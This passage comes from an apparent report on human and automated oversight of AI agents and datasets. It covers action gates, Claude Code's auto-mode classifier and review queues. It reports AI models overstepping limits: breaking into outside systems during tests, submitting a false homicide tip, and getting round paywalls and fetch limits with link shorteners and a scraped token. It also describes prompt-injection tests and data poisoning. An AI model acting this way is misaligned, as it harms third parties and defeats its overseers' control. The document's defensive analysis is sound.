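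A developer who can't accept that loss could discard only the changed images whose web addresses have also changed hands. Carlini and colleagues used these two criteria to look for attacks, and among the larger sites in Conceptual Captions they found only one match, which was serving advertisements. The rule would keep nearly all the resized images, but it would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying it. The changed images it keeps are new records, so they need to go through all the filters again.

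A matching hash also proves only that the image is the one the dataset's makers hashed. The abuse images in LAION-5B matched their hashes. And if the makers compute hashes months after collecting the links, as LAION did, any image that someone substituted in the meantime will have a valid hash.

Datasets built from snapshots have a related weakness. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do will permanently contain the bad edit, and a hash check won't detect it. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. A day's delay would rarely matter for a training run.

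It is safest for a developer to download the data once, hash the stored copy, run the filters on it and train only on files that still match their hashes. Lists of known bad material keep growing, so the developer should scan the stored copy again before each new training run. The scan needs no new downloads, and people have to review only the newly flagged files.

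## Checking an AI agent's actions before they take effect

A developer can store a dataset and scan it again whenever a better filter appears, but no one can sample or audit an AI agent's future actions, because an action doesn't exist until the agent proposes it. An overseer can only stop an action before it takes effect or read about it afterwards in the log of what the agent did.

When people review the log after a session, the agent never has to wait, and reviewers who know how the session ended can judge each step better than someone who had to decide in the middle of it. But finding a deleted customer table in the log doesn't restore it. Reviewing the log is enough on its own only for actions that the organisation can undo, and other actions need to be checked before they take effect.

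An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for a program outside the model to do something, such as edit a file, run a command or open a web page. The check belongs in that program, which can block the request. An instruction to the model is a weaker safeguard because the model can misinterpret it or fail to follow it.

### Sorting actions before they run

Most of an agent's actions are trivial, so a person who had to approve them all would spend the day on file searches. A gate can sort actions by three properties: whether the organisation can undo the action, how far its effects reach, and whether someone with the authority to decide has approved it. One workable procedure is:

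1. Work out what the action would really do. If the agent wants to run a script, examine the contents of the script.
2. Refuse anything on a fixed list of forbidden actions, such as turning off the log or sending passwords outside the organisation.
3. Allow the action if it is part of the task, affects only the agent's own workspace and is easy to undo.
4. Ask a person if the action goes beyond what the user requested, or if it is hard to undo and affects anything outside the workspace. If nobody is available, refuse.
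5. Have a machine check everything else.

The table applies this to a firm's coding agent.

| Proposed action | Can the firm undo it? | What can it affect? | Who authorised it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Yes, from the version history | The workspace | The user, by setting the task | Allow |
| Add rows to a shared test database | Yes, from a backup | Colleagues' tests | The user, by setting the task | Check by machine |
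| Delete old records from the live database | Only partly | Customers | Unclear, as the user only said "clean up" | Ask a person |
| Submit a form on a stranger's website | No | People outside the firm | Nobody | Ask a person, or refuse if nobody is available |
| Use a password found in another team's folder | No | The other team's systems | Nobody | Forbid |

Authority is the easiest of the three to get wrong. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared group of computers and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. The user had really asked for a cancellation, but that job could have belonged to someone else.

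An organisation can also reduce the number of questions by making more actions reversible. If an agent's emails wait in a drafts folder and its deletions go to a recycling bin for 30 days, a person can review them in batches instead of interrupting the agent each time.

### Prompts, isolated environments and classifiers

The simplest check is a permission prompt. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

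An agent can also run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer where it can't reach the network or other files, so nobody has to judge its actions one by one. But useful work often needs that access. Someone has to configure each new capability, and each connection to the outside weakens the isolation.

Staff can also configure a sandbox wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. An overseer who relies on isolation should therefore try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each run.

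Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action before it runs. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code allows file reads, searches and anything the user has specifically permitted without a check. It also allows edits inside the project, because the user can review them in the version history. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

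The classifier first answers only yes or no on whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the same model considers the action again, reasoning step by step. Most actions pass the first check, so Claude Code seldom runs the slower review.

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages. This keeps the agent's arguments and any instructions hidden in a web page from influencing the classifier. But the classifier sometimes lacks the facts it needs. If an agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked that number up or invented it.

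When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually wastes one attempt rather than the whole task. But retries also give a persistent agent more chances to get something harmful through, as they do when an AI tool keeps resubmitting a bad diff. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. For the most serious kinds of action, calling a person after the first block would be safer.

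### How many harmful actions each check catches

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and later 97%. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so these figures alone don't show that people are careless. To learn whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

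The classifier approved only six of the commands that testers rejected. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, so the human check would have added almost nothing. However, the testers were not working on their own code, and developers whose own work was at risk might be more careful. The study also compares only detection rates, so a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

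Anthropic has measured the classifier on several other sets of actions, at different times and with different versions:

| Actions tested | Number | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 83% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 89% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | Not stated | 93% |
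| Synthetic attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | 94.3% |
| Ordinary actions in sessions of Anthropic staff (false alarms) | 10,000 | 0.4% |

The most realistic test of detection has the lowest result and the smallest sample. It covers only 52 actions, so the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 91%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a classifier to recognise too.

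In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that helped more than it hurt. Users can prevent some of these errors by stating in advance what the agent may change, which leaves the classifier less to infer.

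Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm (7 or higher) that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment, but less strongly than it seems to, because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the safety system may flag sessions in the two modes for different reasons.

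Tests against deliberate attacks are even harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page or other content to hijack an agent) ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with every check turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves. The effect of a gate is easier to see in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon after the test.

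Customers' figures can also mislead. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one block even if every action is harmless. Someone would have to read a sample of Gusto's blocks to estimate how many were justified.

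### Ten harmful actions among ten thousand

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 10 of those actions are harmful. A check that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would flag 9 harmful actions and about 100 good ones. A person would then have about 109 alerts to review each day, and only about one in 12 would be for a harmful action.

If N is the number of actions, h the harmful share, r the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, the number of alerts is

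N × (h × r + (1 − h) × a)

When harmful actions are rare, false alarms far outnumber real ones, so the false alarm rate determines nearly all of the person's work. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add only one alert a day. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

Reviewing 109 alerts at five minutes each takes about nine hours. The company could add a slower, more careful check between the first check and the human reviewer. The effect of this second check depends on which actions it examines.

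| Arrangement | Alerts for the person each day | Real alerts | Harmful actions that pass each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 109 | 9 | 1 |
| Another check on flagged actions, which clears 90% of the false alarms and no real ones | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| The same, but it also clears one real alert in ten | 18 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Another check on the actions that passed, with the same error rates and independent mistakes | 209 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

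In the second row, the person's work falls from nine hours to about an hour and a half, but one harmful action in ten still passes. The extra check can't catch these actions because it examines only what the first check flagged. Using it instead on the actions the first check passed would catch most of the harmful ones, but would produce twice as many alerts. As in code review, the extra check would help less if both checks used similar models.

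Auto mode uses the arrangement in the third row. On its own, the quick filter had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the 52 real harmful actions. With the slower review added, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%. If 10,000 actions a day reached this classifier and 10 were harmful, the quick filter alone would block about 858 actions and let 0.7 harmful ones through. The full system would block 48 actions, about 8 of them harmful, and let 1.7 harmful ones through.

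A check that misses one bad action a day will miss 365 a year. If a company can't accept the worst of those, better detection alone won't be enough. The company has to make that kind of action impossible, for example by not giving the agent a password to the live database.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that no check stopped. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), one page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. On 18 July, Claude used the form to report seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the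 page didn't describe a suspect.

Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone. Listing every action to forbid is as hard here as it is in a scanner for model files. A gate that allowed the test only to read pages would have stopped the tip without anyone having to foresee it. It would also have blocked some of the intended tasks, but those could have run on copies of websites.

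The tip did little damage because a check at the receiving website stopped it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, though Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". If the tip had reached a detective, police could have pursued it for weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew.

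The report covers three other kinds of action. Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on outside servers, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In one case, a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it without paying. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

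A gate that checks every action can still miss a restricted web address if it checks only the address as written, because a shortened link doesn't show the real destination. Similarly, a model's name can stay the same when its files change. The gate has to follow the link and check the final address.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works. It also built tools that blocked all the reported cases in a test. Its engineers already knew those cases, so the result is only weak evidence that the tools would block new ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related safeguard for test environments. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape the environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

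### Searching the logs afterwards

Anthropic's earlier investigation of the four break-ins shows how much work a search of old logs can take. It began with about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search had missed a group of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

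It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Reading them at one minute each would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a search with a 47% detection rate would do so one time in 20. The search also concentrated on incidents as serious as the break-ins. Anthropic published the result on 9 September and discovered the false tip 19 days later. An overseer who wants to use logs to catch harm that other checks miss has to decide which kinds of harm to search for, then search often enough to act on the findings in time. A nightly search of the day's outgoing forms and messages would take much less work than searching 481 million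 transcripts, and could have found the tip in July.

### Halting a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI relies less on gates and logs by restricting where a model can act. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into stages for research, internal use and external release. Frontier models train without a connection to the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

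A halt limits damage but is not a gate, because it is ordered only after a harmful action has happened. In the 35 seconds a halt takes, an agent that takes one action a second can take 35 more, and a thousand such agents can take 35,000. Those 35 seconds start only when the halt is ordered, and in the case of the false tip, Anthropic would have given that order only after 72 days. Faster halts are worth little without faster detection. With automatic detection, a halt can end an intrusion that takes an agent several minutes.

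OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These reviews assess the model rather than its individual actions. They make sense because each move gives the model access to more people and systems, so a fault that was harmless in a sealed environment may become harmful. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for written evidence of safety even earlier, before a frontier training run continues. It describes full safety cases, structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, as a goal the company has not yet reached.

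A review before wider use needs evidence of how the model behaves while working, and one way to get it is to replay old incidents. OpenAI reran a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the harmful actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one miss, the model logged in to other running machines under its owner's account and tried to enter some that belonged to colleagues, with no good reason. Another company might not call that low severity, so the people who grade such misses should not be the ones who want to release the model.

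### Harm spread over harmless steps

The main objection to gates on actions is that several actions can cause harm together even if none is harmful alone. Suppose an agent reads a customer list to prepare a report, copies part of the list into a project file and saves the file to a shared code repository. A week later, another agent makes the repository public. A gate could reasonably approve each step, but together they expose the customers' details. Neither agent needs a bad motive. AI control, a separate field of research, studies models that might evade oversight on purpose.

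The objection is correct about gates that judge each action alone, but a better gate considers more context. Claude Code's classifier receives the session's earlier tool calls along with the latest one, and treats a chain of linked commands as one action. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. It also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public destination. When an agent delegates work to a helper agent, the classifier checks the assignment beforehand and the helper's complete list of actions afterwards, though the second check only adds a warning to the results.

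None of this would stop the leak in the example, because the harmful combination of actions is spread across two agents and a week. Someone has to review whole sessions, and related sessions together. If an average session has 200 actions, 10,000 actions a day make 50 sessions. At ten minutes each, a person could read them all in a little over eight hours, or a model could read them all and pass the five strangest to a person. The reviewer should see which data the agent read and where it sent anything, since reads and project edits are the actions a gate is most likely to allow unchecked.

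Such a review prevents harm only if it happens before the step that nobody can undo. The company can therefore hold steps such as making a repository public or sending a file to a customer until a reviewer has looked at everything that led up to them. Most sessions include no such step, so their review can wait until the evening.

Limits on what an agent can do in total work even when no reviewer notices that its small actions add up to a large one. Suppose a gate holds any payment above $500 for a person's approval. An agent that makes 25 payments of $400 moves $10,000 without any review. If the gate also has a limit of $1,000 a day, the agent can make two of those payments, worth $800, before the gate blocks the third. A company can set similar limits on how many customer records an agent reads, how many files it deletes or how many messages it sends, and can issue passwords that expire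 when the task ends.

A limit that is too low interrupts legitimate work, so the company needs the log to find out how much its agents normally do in a day. The company also has to count the total for each project or user, not for each agent. Otherwise an agent that reaches its limit can start another agent with a new limit.

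## Running the gate and dividing a fixed review budget

Work that a gate holds back usually has to wait for a person, so even a gate that works as designed can send reviewers more than they can handle. Delays become serious even before the number of requests reaches that limit.

### How a queue builds up

Suppose a team can review μ = 100 artifacts a day, and people ask to use new ones at random times, at an average of λ requests a day. In the simplest queue model, the mean time from request to decision is 1/(μ − λ) days.

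| Requests a day | Mean time to a decision | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 day | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 day | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps rising | Grows by 10 a day |

If a team can review 100 artifacts a day, a 10% rise in requests, from 90 to 99 a day, makes people wait ten times as long. This is because the team's spare capacity to recover from a busy morning falls from ten reviews a day to one. At 110 requests a day, the team never catches up. After 20 working days, 200 artifacts are waiting and a new request takes about two days.

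The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely around a fixed mean, and that the team works through a single queue in order, like one very fast reviewer. Modeling the team instead as ten reviewers who each finish ten artifacts a day gives an average delay of 0.17 day at 90 requests a day and 1.06 days at 99, so the result near capacity hardly changes. Real delays are often longer because AI agents may submit forty diffs at once. At 99 requests a day, the average takes months to settle, so a team that measures delays for only a few weeks after requests rise to that level will underestimate the long-run average.

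Resubmissions use up capacity too. If reviewers send back one artifact in ten and every revision needs another review, 90 new artifacts a day require 100 reviews, and the team has no spare capacity. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar danger in automated systems, where unrestricted retries add load just when capacity has fallen.

Hiring takes too long to help at once, so an overloaded team has three ways out:

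- It can accept fewer submissions.
- It can make each check cheaper. If a program gathers the evidence that reviewers need and shortens each review by 20%, capacity rises to 125 a day, and 110 requests a day take an average of 0.07 day.
- It can refuse some uses, for example when the firm has already approved a similar model. Refusing 20 of the 110 requests without a review brings the average back to 0.1 day.

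### Limits on submissions

arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers before peer review, chose to limit submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 40,363 papers in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Since 1 October, each submitter has been limited to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

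Submissions still rose, reaching a record 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). That month had an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap. The total is also a poor measure of success. According to Avasthi (2026), the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council blames a fairly small share of authors, who submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If the cap stops those authors, moderators could have less work even in a record month. Their hours and the number of support tickets would show whether their workload has fallen.

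The cap is easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors take turns submitting.

Avasthi objects that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers, can do the same, while the cap restricts honest researchers. A laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years of work, and a student may want to post several thesis chapters. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi would rather have arXiv build better automated checks and process papers faster when they link their claims to data and code.

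The objection is right about who bears the burden, but better checks take time to build and moderators are already overloaded. arXiv could reduce the harm by raising the allowance for submitters whose earlier papers passed moderation, much as Meta gives trusted runbooks a higher daily cap. That would still disadvantage newcomers, who have no record.

A limit on the number of submissions also encourages people to put more into each one. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) therefore measures the load on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. The paper is about institutions such as patent offices, where anyone may submit and no mechanical test can show whether a submission is good. Slowing the growth of the load gains more time than adding reviewers. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years.

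In Naito's design, a program estimates each submission's load from countable features such as pages, claims and references. The institution caps the hours its reviewers spend each week. Submitters who exceed their allowance, or whose submission is unusually heavy, must spend some of their own time before the submission joins the queue. In Naito's example, they wait two hours or more per submission at an office that verifies their identity.

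The extra step must meet four requirements: it involves no judgment of the content, uses no reviewer time, takes a verified person's time rather than money, and must be repeated for each submission. Without the last two, a submitter could buy a way through or clear a thousand submissions at once. Naito offers waiting in an office only as proof that something can meet all four requirements, and does not recommend it as it stands, partly because it would burden disabled people and those in remote places.

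The weekly cap protects reviewers from overwork, but the backlog still grows if the institution admits more submissions than they can handle. In simulations, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. It lost this advantage in most runs if submitters learned to get around the load estimate within about six years. Nobody has tried the design, so Naito assumed the ranges behind these figures. The figures therefore show how the result depends on the assumptions, not what a patent office should expect.

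A company can limit submissions more easily, because it controls its own agents. It could allow each team's agents five unreviewed diffs at a time and stop them from writing more until reviewers have dealt with one. The limit should apply to lines of code as well as diffs, or the agents' owners will have a reason to combine several changes into one diff.

### Approval without reading

Even with a short queue, people may approve artifacts without examining them properly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents on how officials should oversee automated decisions. The research Green cites suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. The policies can therefore do harm by making a faulty system look safe. Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its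 form of human oversight works.

That evidence predates today's AI agents, but recent experiments have had similar results. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed the fault in just 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor way to find weak reviews.

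Time spent was a better sign of whether participants had caught the fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though part of the difference must be the time they spent fixing it. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the faults and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second group included only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

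Better information helps reviewers, but it takes longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 960 actions by AI agents, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file it was about to send. The request looked harmless to anyone who couldn't see the earlier steps.

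| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but both did much better than a short description. They also took at least twice as long, so a reviewer would handle at most half as many requests an hour. In a real workplace, where unsafe requests are rare, people would probably be less alert than these volunteers.

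A review time too short for anyone to have read the artifact is a sign that reviewers are approving work without reading it. A refusal rate close to zero is another. If 3% of artifacts are bad and reviewers catch 80% of those, 200 reviews should lead to about five refusals, and the chance of none is less than 1%. Approvals without comment are a weaker sign, since a careful reader may have nothing to add. At the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues found that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

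An overseer can test reviewers by mixing artifacts with known faults into their queue. The gate must block these artifacts even if a reviewer approves them. Qian and Ge recommend also including natural faults and clean artifacts, because a reviewer who spots a conspicuous planted fault may still miss an ordinary omission. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Planting five faults a month would give a much more precise estimate after a year.

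Reviewers should see the results of their earlier reviews. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions did. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates change as people tire, rotating them between tasks, and removing incentives to approve by default. The most direct remedy is to ask people less often. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argues for sending people only the actions that are uncertain or have a large impact. The same document warns that attackers may flood a reviewer with requests, so when one source sends a sudden burst, reviewers should pause that source rather than review faster.

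### Broken gates, other routes and deadlines

A gate fails open if it lets artifacts through when the check breaks. Suppose a scanner crashes on 2% of files and the program that called it treats a missing result as a pass. Out of 600 files a month, 12 go through unchecked. The bigger danger is that an attacker can build a file that crashes the scanner every time.

The remedy is to fail closed, so that an artifact gets through only with a recorded pass. Hossain and colleagues built a gate with three verdicts: allowed, violation and unknown. It blocks both violations and actions for which evidence is missing. For one agent, it cut the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little loss of legitimate work. That reduction is for the whole gate, so we can't tell from it how much the rule about missing evidence contributed.

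The overseer can detect a gate that fails open by comparing the number of artifacts let through with the number of recorded passes. A sudden fall in refusals is another warning. Jarmak recommends testing a gate by making it fail. An engineer can turn off the scanner in a test system, submit a harmless file that the gate ought to block, and see whether it gets through. The same test shows whether the gate can stop anything, since some reviews are only advisory and a program can still run after a reviewer rejects it.

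A strict or slow gate gives users a reason to bypass it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Prompts that didn't show what a command would do to the files were a factor in 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80. Because the paper examines only reports of damage, its counts can't be used to estimate how often people who turn off the prompts come to harm.

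A company can officially let some changes skip human review, as the firm that He and colleagues studied did when it began to approve some pull requests automatically. If the company writes down which changes may skip review, an auditor can check whether it follows the rule. An artifact that is in use but has no entry in the gate's log is a sign that someone bypassed the gate unofficially. If most of these artifacts come from one team, the overseer should ask what that team needed and how long it would have waited for review.

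Urgency weakens a gate because rushed reviewers check less carefully. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Research that Naito cites found that patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. In a company, the sign is that the refusal rate falls before product launches or when the queue is long, even though the artifacts have not improved.

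An organisation can prepare for urgent cases by deciding in advance who may accept the risk of using work before its full review, and that person should not be the one with the deadline. An emergency approval can, for example, last three days, apply only on an isolated server and require a full review the next morning. If a tenth of all uses rely on emergency approval, the ordinary gate is too slow or people are misusing the exception.

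### Dividing 200 reviews

Suppose a firm's people and AI systems create 10,000 artifacts a month. Only 600 of these are ever used, and people can properly review 200. Programs check all 600 before their first use. People then review the 150 riskiest, including everything the programs flagged. The other 50 reviews go to a random sample of the 450 that would otherwise pass automatically, and the gate holds those 50 until someone has read them.

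To compare this with other ways of using 200 reviews, suppose that 3% of both used and unused artifacts are bad, so the 600 include 18 bad ones. Suppose also that the ranking puts 12 of these in the riskiest 150 and 13 in the riskiest 200, and that reviewers recognise 80% of the bad artifacts they read.

| How people spend the 200 reviews | Bad artifacts they read | Bad uses they stop |
|---|---|---|
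| A random sample of all 10,000 | 6 | 0.3 |
| A random sample of the 600 | 6 | 4.8 |
| The riskiest 200 of the 600 | 13 | 10.4 |
| The riskiest 150, and a random 50 of the rest | 12.7 | 10.1 |

The sample of the whole inventory stops almost no bad artifacts, because only 6% of what it covers will be used. Ranking alone stops the most. Moving 50 reviews to a random sample lets through about three more bad artifacts a year, but the firm learns what its programs and ranking miss.

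Automated reviewers can reliably catch one kind of fault and completely miss another. In a small test described in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer caught five textbook programming errors in every run. For errors that required knowledge of the business to find, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the error and the model. In one case, the reviewer flagged something else in all five runs and declared the faulty code correct.

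If all 50 sampled artifacts are clean, the 3/b rule allows for faults in about 6% of the 450, or 27 artifacts. The limit is higher if reviewers miss faults: about 7.5% with a detection rate of 80%, and about 15% with the 39% rate from the experiment on hidden faults. A single clean month is therefore weak evidence. In this example, six bad artifacts remain among the 450, and the sample would miss all six about half the time. A year of clean samples would lower the limit to about 0.5% with perfect reviewers, provided the firm's tools and ranking had stayed the same.

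The plan also needs spare review capacity. If people can finish 200 reviews a month and the firm plans 200, delays will keep growing under the queue model. If they can finish 220, the mean time to a decision is a twentieth of a month, or about one working day. Reviews of planted faults also have to fit within that capacity.

### When the circumstances change

The best way to divide the reviews depends on how many artifacts people use, whether the firm can undo the harm, and who controls the use. The table still uses 10,000 new artifacts and 200 human reviews a month. Its divisions are reasonable starting points rather than optimal ones.

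| Situation | Programs check | People review for risk | People review at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 600 at first use | 150 | 50 of the other 450 |
| Nearly everything is used | 8,500 at first use | 100 | 100 of the other 8,400 |
| The firm can't undo 120 of the 600 uses | 600 at first use | All 120, and the riskiest 40 of the others | 40 of the other 440 |
| The host doesn't control use | 10,000 at upload | 150, chosen from flagged files that someone requests and the most popular files | The files behind 50 random downloads that nobody has reviewed |

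When people use nearly everything, as with code, 200 reviews cover only 2.4% of uses, and even a perfect ranking couldn't get all 255 bad artifacts reviewed. The random sample gets a larger share of the reviews because the firm can act on the source of a fault as well as the artifact itself. If the sample shows that one coding tool produces most of the bad diffs, suspending that tool may prevent a hundred more. A clean sample of 100 would still be consistent with about 250 bad artifacts among the unread ones, so the firm also needs better automatic checks or fewer submissions.

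A low risk score doesn't justify skipping human review when the harm is irreversible. Reviewers therefore read all 120 artifacts a month whose use the firm can't undo. If 3% of these are bad and reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones, about nine get through each year. For the worst kinds of harm, the firm should add a second reader or change the system so that it can undo the action. If irreversible uses exceed review capacity, the firm should refuse or postpone the rest instead of sampling them.

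A host such as a model hub doesn't control first use, so it runs its automatic checks at upload. It weights its random reviews by downloads and excludes files that people have already reviewed, so that a few famous models don't fill the sample. The host can also publish signed results, which users can use to build their own gates.

### Measurements that reveal a wrong choice

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely remedy |
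|---|---|---|
| Share of bad artifacts among the riskiest and in the random sample | The two shares are similar | Rebuild the ranking, and sample more until it works |
| Serious faults in the random sample | Several are of one kind | Send every artifact of that kind to a person |
| Requests and completed reviews each week | Requests exceed reviews for a month | Limit submissions, make checks cheaper or refuse some uses |
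| Planted faults caught on busy and quiet days | Reviewers catch fewer on busy days | Lower the daily number of reviews |
| Share of artifacts that reach first use | It approaches 100% | Expect little saving from the gate, and act on the tools that produce faults |
| Refusals that a second reviewer overturns | Many refused artifacts were good | Loosen the check or give reviewers better evidence |

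Naito proposes using such records to set reviewers' workload. An institution can plot reviewers' daily load against their error rate and set the limit below the point where errors begin to rise.

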